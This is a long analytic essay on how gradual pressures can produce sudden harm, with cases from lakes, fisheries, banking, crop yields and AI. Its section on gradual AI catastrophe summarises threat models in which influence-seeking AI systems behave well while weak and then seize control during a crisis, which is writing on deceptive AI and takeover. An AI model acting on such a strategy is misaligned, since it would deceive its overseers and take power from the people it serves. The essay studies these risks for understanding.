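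Outside medicine, the effect seems to depend on how people use AI. Aouad and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which programmers learned a new software library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on later tests of understanding and weren't significantly more productive. Participants who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions themselves kept more of their skill. Park and colleagues cite a similar result, in which students who had used GPT-4 did 17% worse than others in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss.

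These studies give fairly good evidence that AI can reduce learning and public contributions, and weaker evidence that it erodes skills people already have. None shows a threshold. To find one, researchers would have to vary the accuracy of AI advice over several levels and measure how much people learn at each. Most of the studies also measure individual skill, whereas a knowledge collapse requires a whole community to lose what it knows.

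### Can AI replenish the stock?

Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself, and in mathematics it does. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, and in 2026 AI systems solved long-standing open problems. A proved theorem also doesn't go out of date, unlike shared knowledge in the model.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection in an extension where AI adds an amount S of public information each period:

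next period's X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + E + S))

With S above zero, shared knowledge can no longer vanish, but more accurate advice still lowers it because people make less effort. The researchers think AI can add real knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs, and that this is harder where checking is slow or costly. For example, a new medical treatment may take years to test.

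The concession in this reply may be larger than it seems. In the worked example, people added about 254 units of public information per period before AI. If AI added 1 unit, the shared part would be right 79% of the time even if nobody made an effort, and with 10 units, 92% of the time. Even 1 unit would also turn the jump into a smooth decline. Such small amounts are enough because this community originally produced far more information than it needed. A smaller community would need AI to add more relative to what its own members produced.

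The benefit of the mathematical proofs also depends on what counts as shared knowledge. In the model, everyone can use public information without effort. If a result is useful only to people who understand it, a library of AI proofs does little good until somebody studies them.

### Older experts

The people in the model live for one period, and all of them respond to AI in the same way. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap. Older experts teach, write and correct others' work, often for the sake of their students or their reputation, and AI advice doesn't remove those motives. Robbins points out that even a few such people would have the same effect in the equations as information produced by AI, so zero would no longer be a steady state.

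This is a good objection to the prediction of a complete collapse. But today's experts learned much of what they know by doing work that AI now does for beginners. If fewer beginners become experts, the supply of teachers will eventually shrink. The older generation could delay the loss of knowledge without preventing it, like the adult trout in Lake 223 that survived after the lake had become too acidic for them to breed. The loss could speed up once the last people trained without AI retire.

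## Scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe

Several researchers have described routes to AI catastrophe that are slower than the sudden takeover by a very capable system in the best-known stories. In these slower scenarios, people lose control of society bit by bit as they hand more of its work and decisions to AI. No historical record can confirm or refute these scenarios, but one can still ask whether the steady change in each would lead to sudden harm.

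The proxies in these scenarios are common measures of success such as profit, economic growth and reported crime. They leave out people's control over society, meaning their ability to change its course if they dislike where it is going. The proxy gap is how much less control people have than these measures suggest, and it has no agreed unit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes tracking several quantities, such as workers' share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Until researchers agree on a measure, it will be harder to test whether this gap is growing steadily than to test the same claim about a gap measured in tonnes of fish.

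### Drift without a breaking point

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to find ways to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies. In Christiano's story, companies eventually raise their profits mostly by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding their own failures.

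For a while people notice such problems and fix the proxies. As society becomes more complex, they need AI for this work too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Human reasoning slowly loses influence over where society is heading. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer for a while.

The first part of Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes a gradual catastrophe, which he calls "going out with a whimper". For the harm to be sudden, the scenario would need a threshold, such as the point at which attempts to fix the proxies stop working. But different institutions could reach that point at different times, so the overall loss might still be gradual.

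Even so, the whole decline could be short. In the comments on the post, Christiano conceded that the first part was misleading about this. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely fast technological change. The decline it describes could therefore look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later. The harm would then be abrupt because the gap grew quickly, even if the damage function were not steep.

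Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that partial human control would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the damage, while people who had already lost the power to do this would lose nearly everything else. If so, control would move toward one of two stable states, and a small difference at a critical time could determine which. The hopeful half of the argument depends on people being able to check the AI's work, because a slightly untrustworthy system could design a successor that only looks more trustworthy.

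### Many systems failing at once

Christiano explains why the harm in the second part of the post is sudden. Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence for itself will also score well, because good scores are a way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thinks it very plausible that it would.

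While influence-seeking AI systems are weak, they benefit from being useful. Meanwhile, society comes to rely so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems gain more by taking control than by cooperating. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations unlike those they were trained on, and they fail too.

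Society's dependence on automation grows smoothly, but an AI system's behaviour could change suddenly. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 20, a successful attempt to take control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It makes the attempt once its chance of success exceeds 20%. If that chance rises from zero by one percentage point a year, the system behaves well for 20 years, and nobody could predict the attempt from its record. The gap between the metric and human welfare then jumps, as it did in the traffic experiment when larger agents suddenly stopped merging.

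One objection is that the most influential systems have the most to lose from chaos, so they would have a reason to restrain the others. In the example, that might raise the value of cooperation from 20 to 60. The switch would then come at a 60% chance of success instead of 20%, but it would be just as sudden.

The danger also depends on whether systems fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail in unrelated ways. Suppose a country has 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month, and can cope unless 10 or more fail in the same month. If the failures are independent, the chance of that happening in a given month is about 1 in 13 million. If all the systems share a flaw and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 100. Both cases average one failure a month, so the average would not reveal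 the difference.

### Running out of land, water and air

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario called the "Production Web", in which companies that automate their management outcompete those that don't. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until together they can operate without people. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, but less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run down until people can no longer survive.

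Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate managers first, and in another, engineers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or fall behind. Every version has the same ending because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates fastest. Critch concludes that shutting down or fixing one company or AI system would not be enough to prevent it.

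Critch explicitly describes the depletion as gradual and implies a limit below which people cannot survive, but doesn't say that the deaths would come suddenly. The most natural reason to expect sudden deaths is that the carrying capacity for humans falls below the number of people alive. Suppose the world's farmland can feed 12 billion people, 8 billion are alive, and companies take over 1% of the original farmland each year. With fair sharing, nobody has to go hungry for 33 years. After that, the land can feed 120 million fewer people each year. The harm starts after a long delay, but then it grows steadily instead of jumping.

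A sudden mass death would require something more, such as farms running out of groundwater that had served as a buffer. Falling oxygen could also produce a sharp threshold, because everyone breathes the same air and has roughly similar needs. But the atmosphere holds so much oxygen that only industry on an enormous scale could use up enough of it.

A more important threshold may come earlier in the story, when the deaths become unavoidable. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to people's basic needs, so nobody can stop them. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later personal estimate by Critch of how fast this might go. In 2024, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely ceding control in the 2030s, with the last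 deaths in the 2040s. This implies a decline over one or two decades.

### A weakened society and a triggering event

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse from which society can't recover.

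*Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026) describes the same relationship more generally. Only a powerful shock can push a resilient system into another state, but slow changes such as growing inequality reduce its resilience.

In a simple model, a society's resilience, meaning the largest shock it can absorb, starts at 10 and falls by 0.2 a year. The chance of a shock larger than s in any year is 1 in 2ˢ.

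| Year | Resilience | Chance of collapse that year | Chance of collapse by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 20 | 6 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 30 | 4 | 6% | 38% |
| 40 | 2 | 25% | 87% |

The collapse is sudden even though the model has no critical level of resilience and the risk doubles every five years throughout. After 30 years without a collapse, a society may look as healthy as it did at the start, but a much smaller shock could destroy it.

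Kasirzadeh refers to critical thresholds but leaves their values to other work, and she treats finding early signs of a threshold as an open problem. Her hypothesis is therefore compatible with both a sharp tipping point and a smoothly rising risk like the one in the table. The difference matters for policy because it would make sense to stop just short of a sharp tipping point, whereas every loss of resilience adds to a smoothly rising risk.

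Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and hackers have turned household devices into weapons. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots break out, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The story doesn't clearly show that the accumulated damage matters. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the story's trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A minor failure that people in 2025 would have repaired within a week would have made the point better. The trigger also grows out of the same cyber threats that have been weakening society, so it isn't really an outside event.

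Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel quickly, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover from them, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

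### Irreversible without being sudden

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They argue that if AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push people out and weaken the incentives to look after them.

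Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and citizens tend to have less influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to lose influence in a similar way if their government lives on taxes from AI companies.

Losses in one area also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the government supports displaced workers, they come to depend on it for income as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

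This argument depends on irreversibility but not on a threshold. Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence every year and can never regain it. Half is gone after about 23 years and 95% after about 98. The loss is permanent even though no single year is much worse than the one before. Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a question for future research. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a threshold and reports that human institutions reach it within 15 to 20 years in simulations without safeguards. That figure comes from an assumed model of institutions, so it has little value as a forecast.

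The argument still allows for a plausible threshold. Governments have always had to worry that soldiers and police might refuse orders. That check may weaken only slightly while machines do half of the work, then disappear once a small, loyal group can do the rest.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* also includes a graph of wages as AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The graph draws on simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which show how a gradual cause can have a fairly abrupt effect.

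In the simplest version of their model, machines can do a share s of all tasks and people do the rest. Every kind of task is necessary, and doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. There are K units of machinery and L units of labour. If the ease of substitution between tasks (the elasticity) is 0.5, then

output Y = 1/(s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

wage = ((1 − s) × Y/L)²

These formulas hold until s reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point, labour is no longer scarce, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of machinery. The table uses 9 units of machinery and 1 of labour, which puts this point at 90%.

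| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 95% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first because workers become the bottleneck in a much more productive economy. If machines take over 2% of all tasks each year, wages rise for 34 years and then fall by about three-quarters over the next 11. Output grows throughout those 45 years, so someone who watched only economic growth would see nothing wrong. Workers' share of output falls much earlier than wages do.

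The collapse is not inevitable. More machinery makes labour scarcer, and doubling K from 9 to 18 would move the point at which wages bottom out from 90% to about 95%. Korinek and Suh show that wages can rise forever if enough tasks remain too hard to automate. Reserving jobs such as priest and judge for people would also help. In their fastest scenario, machines can do everything within five years. Korinek's summary of the results, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), puts the start of the wage collapse in year three.

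Lower wages need not make people poor, since they could live on investments or government payments. Relying on government payments, however, brings back the worry about depending on the state. The wage model therefore supports the disempowerment argument by showing how people could suddenly lose income, but it doesn't show how they could suddenly lose everything.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out resistance. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and that they treat people as onlookers. Historically, people have fought back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on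 AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising.

The charge that both papers use only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself shrinks as damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and explain how AI could weaken each one. For example, a strike loses its force if the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it starts. Jedlička has a stronger case in saying that neither paper takes seriously the possibility that conflict could change the outcome.

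His historical examples also have limits. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. More importantly, the workers in these examples had leverage because employers and governments still needed people, so past strikes and riots can't test what Kulveit and colleagues predict will happen when that need disappears. The oil states are a closer comparison and give the prediction some support.

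Resistance could itself be abrupt. Jedlička cites Mark Granovetter's 1978 work on thresholds in crowds. In Granovetter's example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, a third will join if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion now needs two, only the first person riots. Two societies with almost identical levels of anger could therefore respond very differently. Jedlička argues that a social upheaval could come before the technology people fear, if enough of them expect that technology to arrive. He also warns that an upheaval could fail and strengthen those already in power.

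### When people notice too late

So far, a widening gap has often prompted people to correct it. But they have to notice it, and in most of these scenarios something hides the harm. In Critch's story, cheap goods make it hard to show a court that the companies are hurting anyone. In the wage model, rising pay hides the harm for decades. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) adds that slowly accumulating harms lack a single event that attracts attention, and that their causes are hard to establish. For example, if someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may be causing the isolation, or the person may be using it because they are isolated.

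Christiano adds that people who are good at fixing small problems may never experience a medium-sized failure, which might have persuaded them to act before a large one.

A last invented model puts the two sides together. Let the gap g run from 0, where people have full control, to 10, where they have none. AI widens it by 1 a year. Once people notice the gap, they push back and close it by

0.5 × g × (1 − g/10)

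units a year. The first g is Jedlička's point, that a larger gap provokes a stronger response. The bracket is the point made by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, that people with less control can do less about it.

| Gap when people notice | Net change per year at first | Where the gap ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.8 |
| 7 | −0.05 | 2.8 |
| 8 | +0.2 | 10 |

If people notice in year 7, they regain most of their control, though the gap takes about 26 years to shrink to 3. If they notice a year later, they lose their remaining control in about four more years, because they can't recover once the gap passes about 7.2. A buffer that hides the harm for one extra year can decide the outcome, even though the gap has grown at a constant rate.

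Without the bracket, the gap would settle at 2 no matter how late people noticed. So the disagreement is largely about whether people can still push back effectively after they have lost much of their control. Noticing the gap early matters most if they can't. People can act before harm occurs by responding to a forecast or to a measure that moves early, such as workers' share of output. But a warning doesn't guarantee action, as Canada's cod quota for 1989 showed.

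## What the cases share and where they differ

In four of the seven cases, people have already suffered the harm. In AI training, researchers have measured the gap in experiments, but sudden harm to users is still a prediction. The last two rows of the table describe predictions about whole societies.

| Case | Proxy | Neglected condition | How smoothly the gap grew | Source of abruptness | Another measure that showed the gap | Can people reverse the harm? |
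|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acidified lakes (observed) | Sulphur dioxide near the ground | Acid falling downwind | Fairly smoothly, over decades | The soil's buffer ran out | Chemistry of soil and water | Partly, over decades |
| Northern cod (observed) | Catch rates | Size of the stock | Slowly at first, then probably fast in the early 1990s | Worse conditions hit a small, concentrated stock | Inshore gillnet catches | Partly, after 30 years |
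| Hospital beds (observed) | Bed occupancy | Waiting time | Smoothly, but faster and faster | Spare beds and staff ran out, though the sharp threshold is disputed | Waiting times | Crowding yes, deaths no |
| Subprime mortgages (observed) | Estimated default risk | True default risk | Slowly until 2004, then with a jump as house prices fell | Thin capital and a run by lenders | Errors of default models, two years late | Emergency loans can end a run but not undo bad loans |
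| AI training (gap observed, harm predicted) | Reward model's score | Real quality of answers | Smoothly in most experiments, suddenly in some | A switch of strategy, or a service that needs a minimum quality | Human judgements of sample answers | Yes, if developers keep an earlier version |
| Human knowledge (predicted) | Quality of today's decisions | Shared knowledge | Quickly at first, then more slowly | A stable state disappears | Effort people put into learning | Only if enough knowledge remains |
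| AI catastrophe (predicted) | Profit, growth, reported crime | People's control over society | Steadily, by assumption | Joint failures, a shock to a weakened society, or none | Workers' share of output | Mostly not |

Every case has a second measure that could reveal the gap, but having one was often not enough. Canada's fisheries minister had the scientists' lower estimate in 1989 and still allowed almost twice the catch they recommended. Errors in the models that predicted loan defaults appeared only after two years of repayments, and by then lenders had made two more years of loans.

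The lakes are the best example of a gap that grew fairly steadily and then did sudden harm. The cod and the mortgages fit less well, because in both the gap itself probably widened abruptly near the end. None of the four observed cases clearly involves a second stable state. The run by short-term lenders comes closest, since each lender's fear gives the others a reason to withdraw their money.

### How common are thresholds?

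Sudden disasters attract more attention than slow declines, so we can't tell from famous cases how often steady pressure leads to sudden harm. A fairer sample would consist of studies chosen without regard to whether they found a threshold.

Hillebrand et al. (2020) put together such a sample in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*. They took 4,601 results from 24 meta-analyses (studies that combine many earlier studies) and divided them into 36 sets. The pressures included fertiliser, warming, fishing and changes in land use. Each result compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, for example plant growth in warmed and unheated plots. The sample covers field experiments and observations but no laboratory work.

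The studies in each set ranged from weak to strong pressure, so the researchers could look for signs of a threshold.

| What the test looked for | Sets where it found this |
|---|---|
| Responses that change as pressure rises | 23 of 36 |
| A change in how widely the responses vary | 8 of 36 |
| Responses that fall into separate clusters | 0 of 36 |

The second test makes sense because responses should vary more near a threshold, when some sites have crossed it and others haven't. But in three of the eight sets the variation grew only at the highest pressure, and in two it shrank. The other three fit a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on microbial respiration.

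When the researchers pooled all the sets, variation rose sharply only in the top 3.5% of the pressure range. They compare this to hitting an ecosystem with a sledgehammer, which would transform it whether or not it had a threshold. They found large responses at very low pressure too, and worry that people who look for thresholds will overlook this damage.

The tests may have missed real thresholds. Hillebrand et al. checked this with simulated data. Without noise, the tests together could tell sudden responses from gradual ones in most scenarios, but even moderate noise made the search for clusters fail. The paper is less clear about the test of variation. Its main text says that minor variation can hide a threshold, while its methods section reports reliable detection when the noise is less than half the size of the effect. Finding no clusters in 36 sets is therefore weak evidence against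 thresholds, and finding so few changes in variation is somewhat stronger evidence.

In a 2021 reply, Lade et al. argue that thresholds also disappear from pooled data because they occur at different levels of pressure in different places. The same may be true of different hospital wards. For example, a test for clusters could still separate lakes that have lost their fish from lakes that haven't, but only if the lakes lose similar amounts of fish and the surveys are accurate.

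Hillebrand et al. (2021) answer that published examples of thresholds are a biased sample, because finding no threshold is rarely enough for a paper on its own. They agree with Lade et al. that thresholds exist and are hard to detect, but disagree about what managers should do. Lade et al. cite experiments in which people who knew of a threshold kept a safe distance from it. Hillebrand et al. reply that real managers rarely know whether there is a threshold, and that official limits tend to become targets. For example, when scientists give a range for a fishing quota, governments often choose a figure near the top.

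The 2020 result also calls for care because it covers what ecosystems do, such as how much they grow, and not which species live in them. In the acidified Lake 223, plant production held up while about a third of the surveyed species disappeared, so a study of production alone would have missed the damage. Hillebrand et al. think thresholds are unlikely to be more common for species than for functions, but Lake 223 is a reason to doubt that.

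The studies were also short, rarely lasting more than tens of generations of the organisms. An emptying buffer is a reason to expect more thresholds to appear with time, although Hillebrand et al. see no strong reason to expect this. If a buffer of 50 units absorbs 3 units a year, it lasts almost 17 years, and a five-year experiment will find no harm. *Special feature*, which draws together several long-term ecological records, describes multiple cases in sediments of ecosystems reorganising in response to outside pressure.

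Ecologists still disagree about how common thresholds are. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* calls threshold responses common and points out that some ecosystems absorb a great deal of disturbance without a matching loss of function. Insects that kill half the trees in a forest, for example, may not halve its growth. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes the dispute partly to researchers studying different systems at different scales. The 36 sets can't settle how common thresholds are in banks, hospitals or AI systems, which work quite differently.

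### Crops above 29 °C

A sharp bend is easier to find in a single kind of system with plenty of data. *Nonlinear temperature effects indicate severe damages to U.S. crop yields* (Schlenker and Roberts, 2009) matched county harvests with weather records that cover the whole range of temperatures within each day. Warmth helps corn up to about 29 °C, soybeans up to 30 °C and cotton up to 32 °C, but more heat than that does great damage.

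Daily average temperatures hide how long corn spends above 29 °C. If the temperature swings smoothly between 17 °C and 33 °C, the day's average is 25 °C, but corn spends eight hours above 29 °C. A day that stays at 25 °C has the same average and no hours above 29 °C. Using only daily averages would therefore make the bend at 29 °C look more gradual than it is.

*Estimating the Impact of Climate Change on Crop Yields* (Schlenker and Roberts, 2008), an earlier version of the work, found the same shape in comparisons across time and across places. Farmers in hot places have had time to adapt and still face the same pattern, which suggests that adaptation within a crop is limited. The paper predicts that if farmers keep growing these crops in the same regions, average yields will fall by 31–43% by the end of the century under the slowest warming scenario and by 67–79% under the fastest.

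This is strong evidence that a damage function can bend sharply. Above 29.1 °C, each further degree reduces corn yield by much more than each earlier degree raised it, but crossing that threshold doesn't kill the crop. A season also mixes many temperatures, so the yearly harvest can fall fairly smoothly as the climate warms.

### Do shallow lakes have two stable states?

Shallow lakes, which can be clear or murky, are the classic example of a system with two stable states. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, still counts them among the best-documented cases. It adds that the strength and even the existence of the two states depend on a lake's depth, water circulation and environmental changes. It also reports studies in which the amount of algae changes linearly with nutrient levels over several years.

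Summer measurements from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America show this straight line. In any single year, nutrients predict algae only loosely, and the scatter could easily hide two states. In five-year averages, nutrients explain more than 80% of the variation, and the lakes don't separate into a clear group and a murky one. Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes*, also report consistent long-term relationships. (Chlorophyll-a is a pigment that researchers use to measure algae.)

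Averaging can hide alternative states. A lake that is clear for two years and murky for three has an average clarity somewhere in between. In simulations, lasting alternative states remained visible in the averages, but lakes with occasional, unstable ones looked much like lakes with none. The dispute is therefore partly about how long a state has to last before it counts as stable.

*Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) warns that even if a snapshot of many lakes shows two groups, some of the lakes may be in a long transition and not in a stable state. The model in which a lake tips at one nutrient inflow and recovers only at a much lower one still explains hysteresis well, but it probably describes fewer real lakes than ecologists once thought.

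### Telling a jump in the gap from a jump in the damage

Four explanations of sudden harm predict different results when people measure the gap, stop its growth or partly reverse it. The table assumes that people measure the gap as the pressure on the system, such as the flow of nutrients into a lake.

| Explanation | Measured gap | If the gap stops growing beforehand | If the gap shrinks slightly afterwards |
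|---|---|---|---|
| The gap jumped | Shows a break | No sudden harm | Harm falls slightly |
| Steep damage function | No break | No sudden harm | Harm falls steeply |
| A buffer emptied | No break | Harm still comes, but later | Harm falls slightly |
| A stable state disappeared | No break | No sudden harm | Harm stays high |

The first step is to measure the neglected condition separately from both the proxy and the harm, and to check whether that series has a break. This takes more data than one might think. Suppose one gap grows steadily from 1 to 10 over ten yearly surveys, while another stays at 3 for the first five and is 8 for the last five. The two gaps never differ by more than 2 in any year. If each survey is typically off by 3, choosing the pattern that fits the data better will give the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If each is typically off by 1, that falls to about 1%.

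The separate measure can also be wrong. For the northern cod, research surveys may have become better at catching fish just as the stock was shrinking. A scoring rule can create a jump by itself, as some all-or-nothing tests of AI abilities did. An accurate series without a break rules out a jump in the gap, but it doesn't show which of the other three explanations is right.

If cases have equal gaps but different buffers, and harm comes later where the buffers are larger, the buffer is a plausible cause of the delay. One could compare lakes on granite and on limestone under the same acid rain, or banks with similar loans and different amounts of capital. The gaps need to have been equal throughout the cases' history, because a buffer responds to the running total. The cases may also differ in other ways, as when a well-capitalised bank has had better managers.

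A difference in timing could also mean that the places have thresholds at different levels. Places where the gap stopped growing can help distinguish this explanation from a difference in buffers. In the earlier example, where the gap widens by one unit a year, a lake with a buffer of 50 fails in year 12. A lake with no buffer and a threshold at a gap of 12 fails in the same year. But if the gap stops at 5 in year 5, the lake with the buffer still fails shortly after year 20, and the other never fails. This is why the long delay at Big Moose Lake is evidence of a buffer.

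The last test is to reverse the pressure and look for hysteresis. Alternative stable states produce it, but so does an empty buffer, so hysteresis alone is not evidence of a second stable state. In the same example, a gap of 11 does no harm in year 11, and a gap of 12 does 10 units of harm in year 12. If the gap then returns to 11, harm falls only to 9, because the buffer that used to absorb the excess is now empty.

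It takes time to tell a draining buffer from alternative stable states. If two places have the same constant gap, but one starts with a full buffer and the other with an empty one, they will suffer the same harm once the full buffer runs out. But two lakes in different stable states would stay different for as long as the nutrient inflow stayed the same and nothing disturbed them.

Slow recovery can look like hysteresis too. Suppose damage covers half the remaining distance to its new level every ten years, and people cut the pressure overnight from 10 to 5. After five years the damage is still about 8.5, and anyone who stopped measuring then might conclude the system was stuck. After 30 years it has fallen to about 5.6.

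Few records are long enough to tell the difference. Capon et al. (2015) found that most studies claiming such shifts in fresh water lacked convincing evidence or suitable data, and found few reports of recovery after people reduced the pressure. Lake Veluwe is one of the exceptions, and Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed its long-term data in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists five requirements for a real tipping point: an abrupt shift, a reinforcing feedback, a gradual cause, two clusters of states and hysteresis. The lake in that study met some of them, but testing for hysteresis would have required a longer record with several swings between wet and dry years.

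Reversing the pressure is also impractical in many of the other cases. Nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with house prices going back up, and people who have lost control of an AI system may be unable to regain control for an experiment.

### Critical slowing down

Statistical warning signs may precede some tipping points. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and others argued that many different systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down.

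The harvest model of a fish stock shows why. Near a stable stock, a small deviation x shrinks according to

dx/dt = −λx, with λ = r√(1 − H/Hmax)

Here H is the yearly harvest, Hmax is the largest sustainable harvest, and r is the growth rate of a small stock. As H approaches Hmax, the recovery rate λ falls to zero. The table uses the earlier values, r = 0.4 and Hmax = 100, and assumes that random shocks of constant size keep disturbing the stock.

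| Yearly harvest | Stable stock | Years to recover halfway | Correlation with the previous year | Variance, compared with no fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 80 | 724 | 3.9 | 0.84 | 2.2 |
| 96 | 600 | 8.7 | 0.92 | 5 |
| 99 | 550 | 17 | 0.96 | 10 |

A stock that recovers slowly still shows the effects of last year's shocks this year. Its size therefore becomes more similar from one year to the next, and it also swings more widely because the effects of successive shocks add up. Researchers look for these two signs, rising autocorrelation and rising variance, in data from systems they can't disturb on purpose.

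This method doesn't require a detailed model of the system, but it needs a lot of data. With 30 yearly surveys, an estimate of the correlation will typically be off by about 0.1, which is more than the difference in correlation between harvests of 80 and 96.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a whole-lake experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The results were encouraging because warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, though not necessarily that long before it began to change. The experiment had only one manipulated lake and one comparison lake, which is a small sample.

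### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the other evidence comes from historical collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that choosing cases because they ended in collapse can create false warnings. A prosecutor commits this fallacy by treating the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the accused is innocent.

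One study simulated a population with constant birth and death rates. The population was never approaching a tipping point, but it could die out if bad luck pushed it below a critical size. Among 266 populations that collapsed this way, rising variance and autocorrelation were more common just before the collapse than in a random sample of the same simulations.

This is because a population can die out by chance only through a run of bad luck. During that run, its size is far from the average, and each observation resembles the last. This appears in the calculation as slowing down, although the population would recover as fast as before if its luck changed.

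Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 populations, and this method produced no false alarms. They caution that it may still have the same problem. Experiments with several copies of a system avoid the problem entirely, because researchers decide in advance which copies to push toward a tipping point.

A forecaster also has to consider the systems that don't collapse. Suppose 5 of 100 lakes are about to collapse, and a warning appears in 4 of them and in 19 of the other 95. The warning catches 80% of the collapses, but only 4 of the 23 warnings are followed by one. A study of past collapses alone would show the 80% but not the 19 false warnings.

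### Recent tests of early warnings

The most direct recent test is on honeybees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) first studies models of a colony in which more and more foraging bees die. The models have a critical death rate, and slowing down occurs before it. In simulations, though, the signs became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of frequent measurements. A year of data showed no lasting warning.

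They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives in northern Italy. Mites infested five of the colonies, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five almost free of mites. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in healthy ones.

The AUC, a standard score for such warnings, is the chance that a randomly chosen colony that collapsed had a stronger warning than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

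| Warning sign | Daily temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
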